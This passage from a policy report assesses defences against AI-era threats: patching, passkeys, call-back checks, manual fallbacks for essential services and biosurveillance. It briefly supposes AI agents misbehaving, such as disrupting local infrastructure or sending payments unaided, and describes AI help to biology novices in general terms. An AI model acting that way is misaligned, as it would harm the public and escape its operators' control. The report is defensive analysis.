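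Binding deadlines deal with the last stage. They are justified where an organisation bears only part of the harm, as when thieves steal its customers' data, because it will tend to wait too long to patch. But one deadline for every machine would be a mistake. A three-day rule for the controller in the example would cost $6,000 to avoid $900 of risk. A common deadline could also push thousands of organisations to install the same faulty patch on the same day.

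Anthropic suggests basing each sector's required patching frequency on what its operators can manage. This is a better approach, particularly if operators can also comply by isolating a machine instead of patching it. Small water utilities and rural hospitals will need help as well as deadlines, and Anthropic proposes sending them engineers and paying for shared security centres.

### The four questions

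Fast patching of internet-facing machines is one of the stronger candidates for a no-regret measure. It is clearly worthwhile even in future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, because attackers already exploit known flaws within days. Installing every patch immediately on every machine doesn't qualify, as the water plant shows. The Great Refactor is low-regret at best until there is evidence of how well the translations work.

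Patching can do harm in any of the four futures, because updates can be faulty or malicious. The danger is greatest when one supplier can change millions of machines at once. Staged rollouts considerably reduce the danger from faulty updates, but they help much less against malicious updates that stay dormant.

Faster patching adds work for the staff who test and install patches and interrupts users with restarts. It also adds work for volunteer maintainers, who receive little of the benefit. Companies that build products on open-source code benefit greatly from it, so they are an obvious source of funding for maintainers.

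Staff can usually remove a bad patch, unless it stops the machine from starting or changes the format of its data. They should therefore back up the machine before any major update and check that they can restore the backup.

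## Phishing-resistant login and verification through a second channel

Patches don't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password or persuades an employee to send money. Most of the ransomware attacks in Sophos's survey began with phishing, other malicious emails or stolen logins. Phishing means tricking people with a message that seems to come from someone they trust, usually to get a password or a payment. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce and more convincing, so the best defences still work when the victim believes the message. Phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site, so the user has no code to give away. Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel arranged beforehand, such as a call to a number the company already has.

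### Messages, voices and faces

Fraudsters used to have to choose between sending a generic message to many people and tailoring one to a single victim. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested how far AI removes this trade-off with 7,741 employees of a German university. For 3,310 of them, a program searched the web for the person's email address, had AI models write a profile from the results, and composed a matching email, such as a conference invitation. About 10% clicked on the link. Generic messages drew clicks from only 3.7% of recipients when AI wrote them and 4.1% when people did.

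A senior researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. Each email took seven minutes to write, or nearly half an hour of an expert's time per click. The AI emails cost about $150 in total, or 45 cents per click. The university had warned its staff to expect a test, which probably lowered all these rates, but letting the emails past the spam filter raised them. Czybik and colleagues used only modest models that an attacker could run privately, so stronger models may well match the human expert.

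*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 101 people in four groups. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, while ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12%. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and the experts.

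Cloned voices are also convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. When 304 listeners heard a real voice and its clone, they judged about 80% of the time that the same person was speaking. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real, and they recognised 61% of the clones as fake, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Knowing the speaker may not help much. In a study cited in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

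The largest listening test suggests that people are also losing confidence in genuine voices. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game, covering 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2% of all fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. Accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% in the 2021 version to 64.1%. The players chose to take part and were listening for fakes, so people who answer an unexpected call probably catch fewer.

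Live video was safer for longer because software couldn't produce a convincing fake in real time. According to *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), software can now do this, and attackers use it to impersonate trusted people in video calls.

### Why training people to spot fakes is not enough

Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent ten different emails over eight months. On average, the click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff. The choice of email mattered far more. Among untrained staff, 1.6%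 clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password and 31% on a fake notice about vacation policy.

Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so a course that people finished might do better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a twelve-month programme in which the share of staff falling for test emails dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Ho and colleagues caution that, without an untrained comparison group, such a drop may partly reflect less convincing emails. Even in this more successful programme, more than a third of employees fell for at least one email during the year.

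An attacker often needs only one victim. If 50 employees receive a tailored email and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. Training that halved the rate to 5% would still leave a 92% chance. Training is more useful for getting staff to report suspicious emails quickly than for preventing every click.

Training people to recognise cloned voices looks even less promising. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 listeners about 12 minutes of labelled examples, but their judgments barely improved. The signs people rely on can also mislead them. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people, who listened for pauses, filler words and emotion. The AI clips had those too, and the listeners were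 right only 37.5% of the time. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but voice software will keep getting better at imitating whatever people learn to listen for.

Software detects cloned voices better than people do. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. But if one call in 1,000 to a finance department used a cloned voice, and the detector were equally accurate on real and fake callers, it would raise about 55 false alarms for every cloned-voice call. Detectors are also less accurate on voices made by systems that were not in their training data. An alarm could be a good reason to check a request, but staff shouldn't skip the check just because the detector raised no alarm.

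### How a passkey login works

A passkey replaces the password with two linked cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key checks them but can't produce them. The private key may be on a phone, a laptop or a security key, which is a small device that plugs into a computer or communicates with it wirelessly. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for passkeys, sets out how to create and use them. For a customer of an online bank, the steps are:

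1. The customer logs in as usual and asks for a passkey. Her device creates a new pair of keys for the bank's site, keeps the private key, and sends the bank the public one.
2. The next time she logs in, the bank's server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. Her browser checks the address of the page and looks for a key that belongs to that site. She approves the login with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
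4. The device signs the challenge together with the address of the page that asked for it, and the browser sends the result to the bank.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose a fraudster builds a perfect copy of the bank's page at a slightly different address. If the bank uses passwords and six-digit codes, a customer who is fooled types both into the copy, and the fraudster's program enters them on the real site within seconds. If she uses a passkey, her browser finds no key for the fake address and signs nothing. The fraudster could pass on a real challenge from the bank, but her device won't use the bank's key on another site. Any signature made for the fake page would cover the wrong address, and the bank would reject it.

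A fraudster can't reuse a recording of an earlier login because the challenge changes every time. Thieves who copy the bank's database get only public keys. The customer's fingerprint doesn't go to the bank. It only unlocks the private key on the device, as *WebAuthn Level 3*, a practitioner's guide, explains. The customer never has to judge whether the page is genuine, so a more persuasive email gives the fraudster no advantage at this step.

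### What happened where organisations adopted it

The early evidence comes from companies that issued physical security keys. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. In the summer of 2022, three employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't get in without the employees' keys. Attackers did break into Twilio, a communications company, in a similar campaign that summer. The companies reported these results themselves, and the results predate today's AI-written phishing, but the protection doesn't depend on how convincing the email is.

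Japan is now trying phishing-resistant login across a whole industry. In spring 2025 criminals hijacked accounts at online brokers, sold the customers' holdings, and used the accounts to buy more of the thinly traded shares they already owned, which moved the price. Kirui (2025), in *Japan’s Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May*, reports 2,910 cases worth about ¥290 billion in April and 2,289 worth ¥200 billion in May, as attackers moved on to smaller firms. Japan's financial regulator, the FSA (2026), revised its guidelines in October 2025 and asked brokers to make phishing-resistant login mandatory by the end of June 2026. The FSA reports that hijackings were continuing at the end of March. Comparing hijackings in the months before and after the deadline should test the measure better than any one company's experience.

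Passkeys are already common. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) estimates that people use 5 billion of them. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account. The alliance is an industry body that promotes passkeys, so its figures on their benefits call for some caution. According to the alliance, its member companies reported in 2025 that 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods, and that passkey logins took 8.5 seconds, compared with 31.2. Although 93% of accounts at those companies were eligible for passkeys, only 26% of logins used one.

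### Where the protection ends

Most accounts with a passkey also have a password, which an attacker can target instead. An attacker might claim on a fake login page that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the user's password and a texted code. An organisation gets the full benefit of passkeys only when it turns off the weaker methods, at least for administrators and finance staff.

Account recovery is harder to secure because people do lose their phones. An attacker can call the help desk with a cloned voice, claim to be a locked-out employee, and ask for a new login. The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer began with an impersonation, and the company expected the attack to cost it about £300 million in profit. Help-desk staff should treat a request to reset a login like a request for a large payment. They could call the employee's manager on a listed number,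 or ask the employee to collect the new key in person.

A passkey also protects only the login itself. Afterwards, the site gives the browser a token that keeps the user logged in. Malware on the user's computer can steal this token, which lets the thief use the account without logging in. Shorter sessions and requiring a new signature before sensitive actions reduce this risk. BIFOLD (2026), a research institute involved in the university phishing study, advises organisations to assume that attackers will take over some accounts and to contain the damage. Backups help organisations recover from any damage they fail to contain.

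### Requests that no login protects

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in London. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call on which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a fake that looked and sounded like a colleague. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

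Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage. Arup said none of its internal systems had been compromised, so a more secure login would have made no difference. The employee was right to doubt the email, but the fraudsters also controlled the video call that settled those doubts.

Families receive similar requests. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) reports that scam calls with cloned voices are the fastest-growing kind of deepfake harm, measured by reported financial loss. Some callers pose as a grandchild in trouble or claim to have kidnapped a relative, while others pose as a finance chief or a supplier. *SENTRY* (2026) points out that a phone call makes people more likely to comply before they stop to think.

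### Calling back, second approvers and code words

The simplest check is to hang up and call the person on a number obtained earlier. In the Arup case, one call to the chief financial officer on the number in the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud. An attacker can fake the number shown on an incoming call much more easily than they can intercept an outgoing call. This works only if the stored number is right, the attacker hasn't taken over the phone line, someone answers, and a junior employee feels free to keep a senior executive waiting. A company can help by having its executives say publicly that they expect the call. To check a supplier's new bank details, staff should call the number in the original contract, since the attacker may have written the one on the invoice.

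With two-person approval, the bank or payment system won't release money until a second employee agrees. Its value depends on whether the second person checks independently. If a fraudster has a 10% chance of deceiving each employee, the chance of deceiving both is 1% when their judgments are independent, but still 10% when the second employee simply trusts the first. At Arup, a second approver would have helped far more by calling London than by joining the same fake video call.

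A code word suits families, who have no staff directory or payment department to check a request with. They agree on a word in person, and anyone who calls for money or help in an emergency must say it. The method works only if everyone remembers the word under stress and no one can guess it from social media, so a pet's name is unsuitable. The person receiving the call must never say the word first. Once someone has used it on a call, the family should choose a new one in case others were listening. If a frightened grandchild forgets the word, a relative can still hang up and call back, or call someone who should be with the child.

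All three methods also make people less likely to ignore a genuine request. As people grow more suspicious of real voices, a parent may hang up on a child who is stranded. A quick check gives the parent a better reason to act than the sound of the voice.

### What these measures cost

The main cost of phishing-resistant login is dealing with lost devices. Suppose a company gives each of its 1,000 employees two security keys at $30 each, so that losing one doesn't lock anyone out. The keys cost $60,000, or $12,000 a year if they last five years, and replacing 100 lost keys a year adds $3,000. If each employee logs in once on each of 220 working days and saves 22.7 seconds each time, as in the FIDO Alliance's figures, the company saves almost 1,400 hours a year, worth about $55,000 at $40 an hour. Those figures come from consumer services that compared passkeys with slow methods such as texted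 codes, so a typical employer would save less. Even a third of the saving would roughly pay for the keys, though not for the staff who set up the system. Support may also get cheaper, since Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use* gives a reduction of up to 81% in login-related help-desk incidents.

Some customers don't have a suitable device for passkeys. According to Washinmura's *Rakuten Securities Further Strengthens Login Security* (2026), about 70% of the Japanese broker's clients used passkeys before the company made them available to people without smartphones. A bank that makes passkeys compulsory may have to lend out security keys or serve some customers at a branch, which would add to the cost of the measure.

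Synced passkeys reduce lockouts by storing copies with a company such as Apple, Google or Microsoft, so that a new phone can retrieve them. But a thief who takes over the user's account with that company may get the passkeys to all their other accounts, and a user locked out by the company may lose them. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports that consumers mostly choose synced passkeys, while businesses mostly choose passkeys that never leave one device. A household can keep using synced passkeys and reduce the risk by protecting the account that stores them with two physical security keys.

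If a company makes 500 payments a year to new or changed bank accounts and verifies each with a ten-minute call, the calls take 83 hours, or about $5,000 of staff time at $60 an hour. They would pay for themselves if they removed a 2% yearly chance of losing $250,000, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of a loss as large as Arup's. Delays to urgent payments could easily cost more than the staff time. A company can limit these delays by exempting small payments and regular suppliers, and by naming deputies for people who are travelling. It shouldn't exempt requests just because they are urgent, since fraudsters would then claim that theirs were.

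### How this differs from identity checks

A passkey shows only that the person logging in controls a key registered earlier, so it works just as well for an account under a pseudonym. It requires much less than some proposals to counter AI impersonation, which would make everyone prove who they are before using a service. The W3C standard also prevents a site from learning whether a user has keys for other sites. A call-back is similarly limited to checking one request between people who already know each other.

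Mandatory identity checks are a form of surveillance that collects documents from everyone, including the vast majority who impersonate nobody. They create new stores of identity documents for thieves to steal. They wouldn't have helped Arup's employee, who knew who the chief financial officer was but couldn't tell that the person on the screen was an impostor. Anthropic asks governments to speed up the adoption of phishing-resistant login and of standards for recording where content came from, neither of which has to involve identity checks for everyone.

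### The four questions, for organisations and households

Organisations have a strong case for phishing-resistant staff login and call-backs for unusual payments even in future A, where AI adds little to today's threats. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in US losses in 2024 to fraud in which criminals impersonated executives, suppliers and others by email, and most of this fraud needed no AI. Both measures therefore look no-regret for most organisations with valuable accounts or large transfers. Two-person approval is worth the delay for payments above some size, which a small firm may rarely reach. It also helps in future C, where AI accidents are frequent, because it stops an AI agent with access to the payment system from sending money on its own.

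However AI threats develop, the main harm these measures can do to an organisation is a lockout at a bad moment, such as when a doctor can't open a patient's record because their security key is at home. Spare keys and a well-guarded emergency procedure make that rare. The employer pays most of the cost and avoids most of the loss, although customers also benefit when their data isn't stolen. Managers can go back to passwords or change a payment threshold within days, whereas a fraudulent transfer often can't be recovered.

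For households, a code word and a habit of calling back take a few minutes and are worth having however AI threats develop. Passkeys for email and bank accounts are nearly as easy to recommend to people who own two suitable devices. For someone with one old phone and nobody to help, a compulsory passkey could do more harm than good, even as it reduced the bank's fraud losses. Requiring passkeys for every customer is no-regret only if the bank also provides a secure way in for people who can't use them. Households can stop using any of these measures at any time, but they need another way to log in before deleting a passkey.

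## Manual fallbacks for essential services

Patches and secure logins make it harder for an attacker to stop a service, and backups help to restore it, but people still need water, electricity and medical care while it is down. A manual fallback is a way for staff to keep a service going, usually more slowly, without the computers that normally run it. It helps whether the failure comes from a storm, a faulty update, ransomware, a misbehaving AI agent or an outage at the company that supplies the AI. But staff forget how to work without automation, and keeping them in practice gets more expensive as automation improves.

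### What a fallback consists of

When the control computers at a water-treatment works fail at night, the staff can keep the water safe only if five things are in place. The pumps and valves need switches or handwheels that work without the computers. The staff need the correct chlorine doses and a plan of the pipes on paper, or on a device with no network connection. Enough people on the night shift must know how to use the equipment. They need radios to reach colleagues at the reservoir, because the phones may depend on the failed network. The supervisor needs the authority to disconnect the computers without waiting for a director's approval.

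If any of these is missing, the others are of little use. An expert can't turn a valve that has only an electric motor, and a handwheel is dangerous if nobody knows how far to turn it. More radios won't help a water treatment works where nobody knows the chemical doses.

The authority to shut systems down is easy to overlook, and it matters most when the computers are still running but staff no longer trust them. Jackson points out that emergency responders may clearly have the right to cut power to a burning building, but that cutting off a data centre because it may be the source of an AI agent disrupting local infrastructure would be far more complicated. Unless responders and firms have prepared for this, they may be unable to work out in time what to shut down.

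### The Ukrainian grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their cursors moving by themselves and opening the circuit breakers at their substations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. To delay the recovery, the attackers also disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, wiped computers, switched off the phone system's backup power, and blocked one company's call centre for three hours with a flood of calls.

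The companies sent engineers to work the substations by hand, and power was back within six hours. More than two months later, the engineers were still working by hand because the companies couldn't operate the breakers remotely. Without them, the blackout would probably have lasted much longer, though nobody knows how long.

E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written for the North American electricity industry, observes that the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated so much. Attackers could open the breakers remotely only because the companies' operators had remote control of them. The analysis recommends setting up a separate communications system for essential work and rehearsing how to cut off remote access quickly. It also rates the effect on the national grid as low, since the blackout was short and affected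 a small share of Ukraine's customers.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to improvise much of its manual fallback when ransomware locked files on thousands of its computers on 19 March 2019. The company shut down its network to stop the spread. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that executives wrote warning signs by hand, photographed them, and texted the pictures to managers around the world.

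Most of the factories could keep running at first because their machinery was not directly connected to the company's main computer system, but they had lost their customer lists and order books. At the plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, the sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* reports that this plant carried on almost as normal, while staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. At another plant, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, customers texted their orders, staff printed them using old computers from storage, and salespeople carried them to the factory floor.

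Hydro was also short of people who could do the work. It had automated some machines so thoroughly that no current employee had ever run them by hand, and retired employees came back to help. Managers concluded that the company had removed too many manual controls and should put some back.

Two days after the attack, Hydro reported that its worst-hit division, Extruded Solutions, was running at about half of normal capacity and partly relying on stock to supply customers. After a week, the division was at 70–80%, except for one unit that was almost at a standstill, according to Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*. The division was close to normal after three and a half weeks, although Hydro was still repairing its computer systems. The other divisions produced almost as much as usual, with a lot of extra manual work.

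Hydro estimates the total cost at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million. Its early estimate for the first week was 300–350 million kroner, so about 40% of the cost came while staff were still working out what to do. The Lichtervelde plant avoided most of this disruption by working from paper documents kept in a ring binder.

### London's blood tests, 2024

Manual fallbacks help much less where staff can do only a small part of what the computers did. In June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for two large groups of London hospitals. Staff went back to paper but could process far fewer blood tests than usual. The two groups had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England.

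The hospitals also couldn't match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which most patients can safely receive. This fallback kept operations going but created a shortage elsewhere, and the national blood service had to appeal for type O donors. In 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death.

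### What a fallback is worth

Let v be the value to users of one day of the service, t the number of days until the automated system returns, and f the fraction of normal demand that staff can meet by hand. The loss that the fallback avoids is then about

f·t·v.

A fallback that costs K a year in staff, training and equipment is worth keeping when p·f·t·v is at least K, where p is the chance of such an outage each year.

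Suppose an electricity company has 200,000 customers, and a day without power costs each of them $50 on average, so v, the total loss per day, is $10 million. After an attack, the company needs five days to rebuild its control system, but its engineers can supply 80% of demand by hand. The fallback avoids a loss of 0.8 × 5 × $10 million, or $40 million. To maintain it, the company keeps eight extra engineers at $80,000 each and spends $160,000 on drills, radios and paper plans. The total is $800,000 a year, or $4 per customer. The fallback pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is at least 2% a year.

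In an emergency, engineers whom the company already employs for other reasons would do most of the work. If better automation made 22 of them unnecessary from day to day, keeping them for emergencies would add $1.76 million a year to costs and raise the break-even chance to 6.4%. If the company dismissed them and could then supply only 20% of demand by hand, customers would lose another $30 million in each outage. Keeping them is therefore worthwhile only if such outages happen at least once every 17 years, approximately.

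The cost of a manual fallback recurs every year and rises as automation takes over the work that used to keep people in practice, whereas storage for backups has generally become cheaper over time. More reliable automation may also make outages rarer, which weakens the case for keeping a manual fallback even though each outage does more harm.

The formula is rough because engineers would reconnect hospitals and water pumps first, making the first 20% of supply worth far more than the last 20%, and because f may fall during a long outage as staff tire and stocks run out. Good backups shorten t, so a company that can restore its systems in a day needs less of a fallback than one that takes a month.

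### How people lose the skill

The number f is the hardest to know because it depends on skills that staff rarely use. Aviation has long had this problem. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

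In a 2014 experiment, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, though many rarely practised. But without the usual displays, they often lost track of where they were or what to do next. Drills should therefore include diagnosing faults and making decisions as well as working the controls.

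The best-known evidence on whether using AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

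Other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggests that the heavier workload may have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it hints that something besides the doctors' skill had changed.

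A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. After they stopped, they did about as well as at the start, allowing for differences between patients. Some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

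Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The doctors they studied had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish conditions are closer to an outage, which takes AI away from people who were using it the day before. The Polish doctors also did nearly half their examinations without AI, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the fall. If the effect is real, the cause may be that people who are used to AI assistance pay less attention without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, and regular practice might not fix that.

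The evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. Neither colonoscopy study tested people who had learned the job with AI. Those people may be the greater concern because, like the Hydro workers who had never run their machines by hand, they would have no earlier skill to return to.

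### Keeping a way to work without AI

In a July 2026 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep ways of running their systems without AI, in case the AI becomes untrustworthy. If they redesign a system so that it can't function at all without AI, failures will be extremely difficult to handle. RAND's simulated AI crises had already exposed a lack of such fallbacks. Jackson concedes that the fallbacks may be less efficient or have "real costs to maintain alongside AI automation".

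Older software can also serve as a fallback from AI. An electricity company that uses AI to run its grid could keep its older control software ready, which would preserve much more of its capacity than sending out engineers. But ransomware could disable the old software along with the new, so the company would still need some people who can operate the breakers by hand. Jackson also cites a proposal for "red lines", parts of the infrastructure where nobody may use autonomous AI agents. Operators there would keep more of their existing skills but forgo any savings from using the agents.

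### Which services need one, and who pays

A full manual fallback makes sense when an interruption would harm people within hours or days, no good substitute exists, and staff can do a useful share of the work by hand. Electricity switching, water treatment, emergency calls and hospital medication qualify. Payments need at least a partial fallback. Banks can't process every payment by hand, but people can still buy food for a few days if shops can accept cash and small offline card payments.

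Many other services need only a safe stop, which is a way to shut down without hurting anyone. A factory that makes window frames can close for a week, but it still needs a tested way to shut down. Hydro's managers worried that a sudden loss of power to heavy machinery could injure workers or release pollution. Some services, such as mobile networks, can't be run by hand, however many staff are available. These need a second automatic system that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

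In a competitive market, a firm that keeps spare staff has higher costs than its rivals, and customers can't easily see what the extra money buys. Even a monopoly has too little reason to pay for spare staff. Suppose each customer of the electricity company in the example spends $5 a day on power. In an outage, the 22 engineers would then save the company only $3 million in sales, but would save its customers $30 million in losses. Judging by sales alone, the company would keep the engineers only if it expected such an outage in more than half of all years.

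A legal requirement solves much of this problem because it applies to every competitor. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority reports that regulations already required Hydro to keep its hydropower plants' systems separate from the rest of its IT, and that those plants escaped the attack. Regulators can let monopolies recover the cost of fallbacks through their prices, while governments may have to pay for those of public hospitals and small water utilities. The rules should require a demonstration, such as meeting half of normal demand for a day without the automated controls, because a written plan doesn't show whether anyone can carry it out.

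### The four questions

The cheap parts of a manual fallback are printed lists, radios, existing manual controls and a clear rule about who may switch over. Even in future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, their benefits easily exceed their costs at most essential services, so they are strong candidates for no-regret measures. Spare crews are low-regret at best for many operators, because their value depends on how often long outages happen. Both the cheap parts and spare crews are worth more in future C, where AI accidents are frequent, because they let staff switch off a misbehaving agent without stopping the service.

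A fallback can do harm in any of the futures. People working by hand make mistakes that automation would prevent, and an engineer who closes the wrong breaker could kill a colleague. Drills can interrupt the service, and printed patient lists can go missing. An untested fallback may also encourage managers to automate further than they otherwise would.

Operators pay for the staff and training, and usually pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers, who also get most of the benefit.

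Managers can cancel drills and dismiss spare staff at any time, but rebuilding the skills takes longer. Hydro could still call on retired workers in 2019, but in another twenty years a company like it may have no one left to call. An operator unsure how much fallback it needs should therefore keep at least a small group in practice, so that they can train others if the risk grows.

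## Biosurveillance for unknown pathogens

Manual fallbacks depend on staff who can come to work, and a serious epidemic would keep many of them at home. Biosurveillance is routine sampling and testing to detect outbreaks early. Most of it tests for a fixed list of known diseases. Pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance can also detect viruses and bacteria that aren't on the list, which will matter more if AI helps people make new ones.

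### Why AI might raise biological risk

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs knowledge, practical skill and materials. AI can supply much of the knowledge and perhaps some of the skill. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But good answers may be of little use to someone who has never handled living cells.

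*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half had AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. They worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When all the tasks were pooled, the best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

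*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that wrong advice from the models may partly explain its result. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can also run some biological design software by themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research by scientists using its Claude models, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect, but nobody knows how much larger.

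### From sewage to warning

Detection starts with a choice of what to sample. Wastewater from one treatment works can cover a million people, including those who never see a doctor, but it dilutes any pathogens they carry. Wastewater from aircraft is richer in human viruses and comes from people who have just travelled. Nasal swabs from travellers are richer still, but collecting them requires persuading each traveller to take part. Clinical laboratories can contribute samples from patients with a respiratory illness who tested negative for the usual causes.

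Air sampling is another option. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3% of air samples contained the Covid-19 virus and 17.2% contained influenza A. The influenza results closely followed national clinical figures, but the Covid results didn't.

The laboratory then uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample, whatever organism it came from. Staff break the DNA and RNA into short fragments, and a machine reads each one. Most of the fragments come from bacteria. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review, cites work in which fewer than 0.6% came from viruses, even after the researchers removed solids and bacterial cells. Most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants, so a laboratory must read an enormous number of fragments to find a rare human virus.

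Software compares the fragments with a library of known genomes and flags any that match a dangerous pathogen. It can also flag a fragment that joins pieces of two different genomes, a possible sign of genetic engineering. SecureBio (2026), a US non-profit, now has AI models examine the flagged fragments first, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

A genetic fragment that matches nothing in the library may still stand out because it is becoming more common. If it appears 4 times in one week's sample, 20 times in the next and 100 times in the one after, its source is doubling about every three days, and staff can see this before they know what the source is. A harmless virus that has always lived in people's intestines would stay at roughly the same level.

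Next, staff have to confirm the signal. They can retest a stored portion of the sample to rule out contamination, collect fresh samples nearby, and ask hospitals about unusual cases. They can also design a quick test for the new sequence. They warn the health department only after confirming the signal, although for a very dangerous pathogen an early warning marked "unconfirmed" makes more sense.

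### Compared with tests for known pathogens

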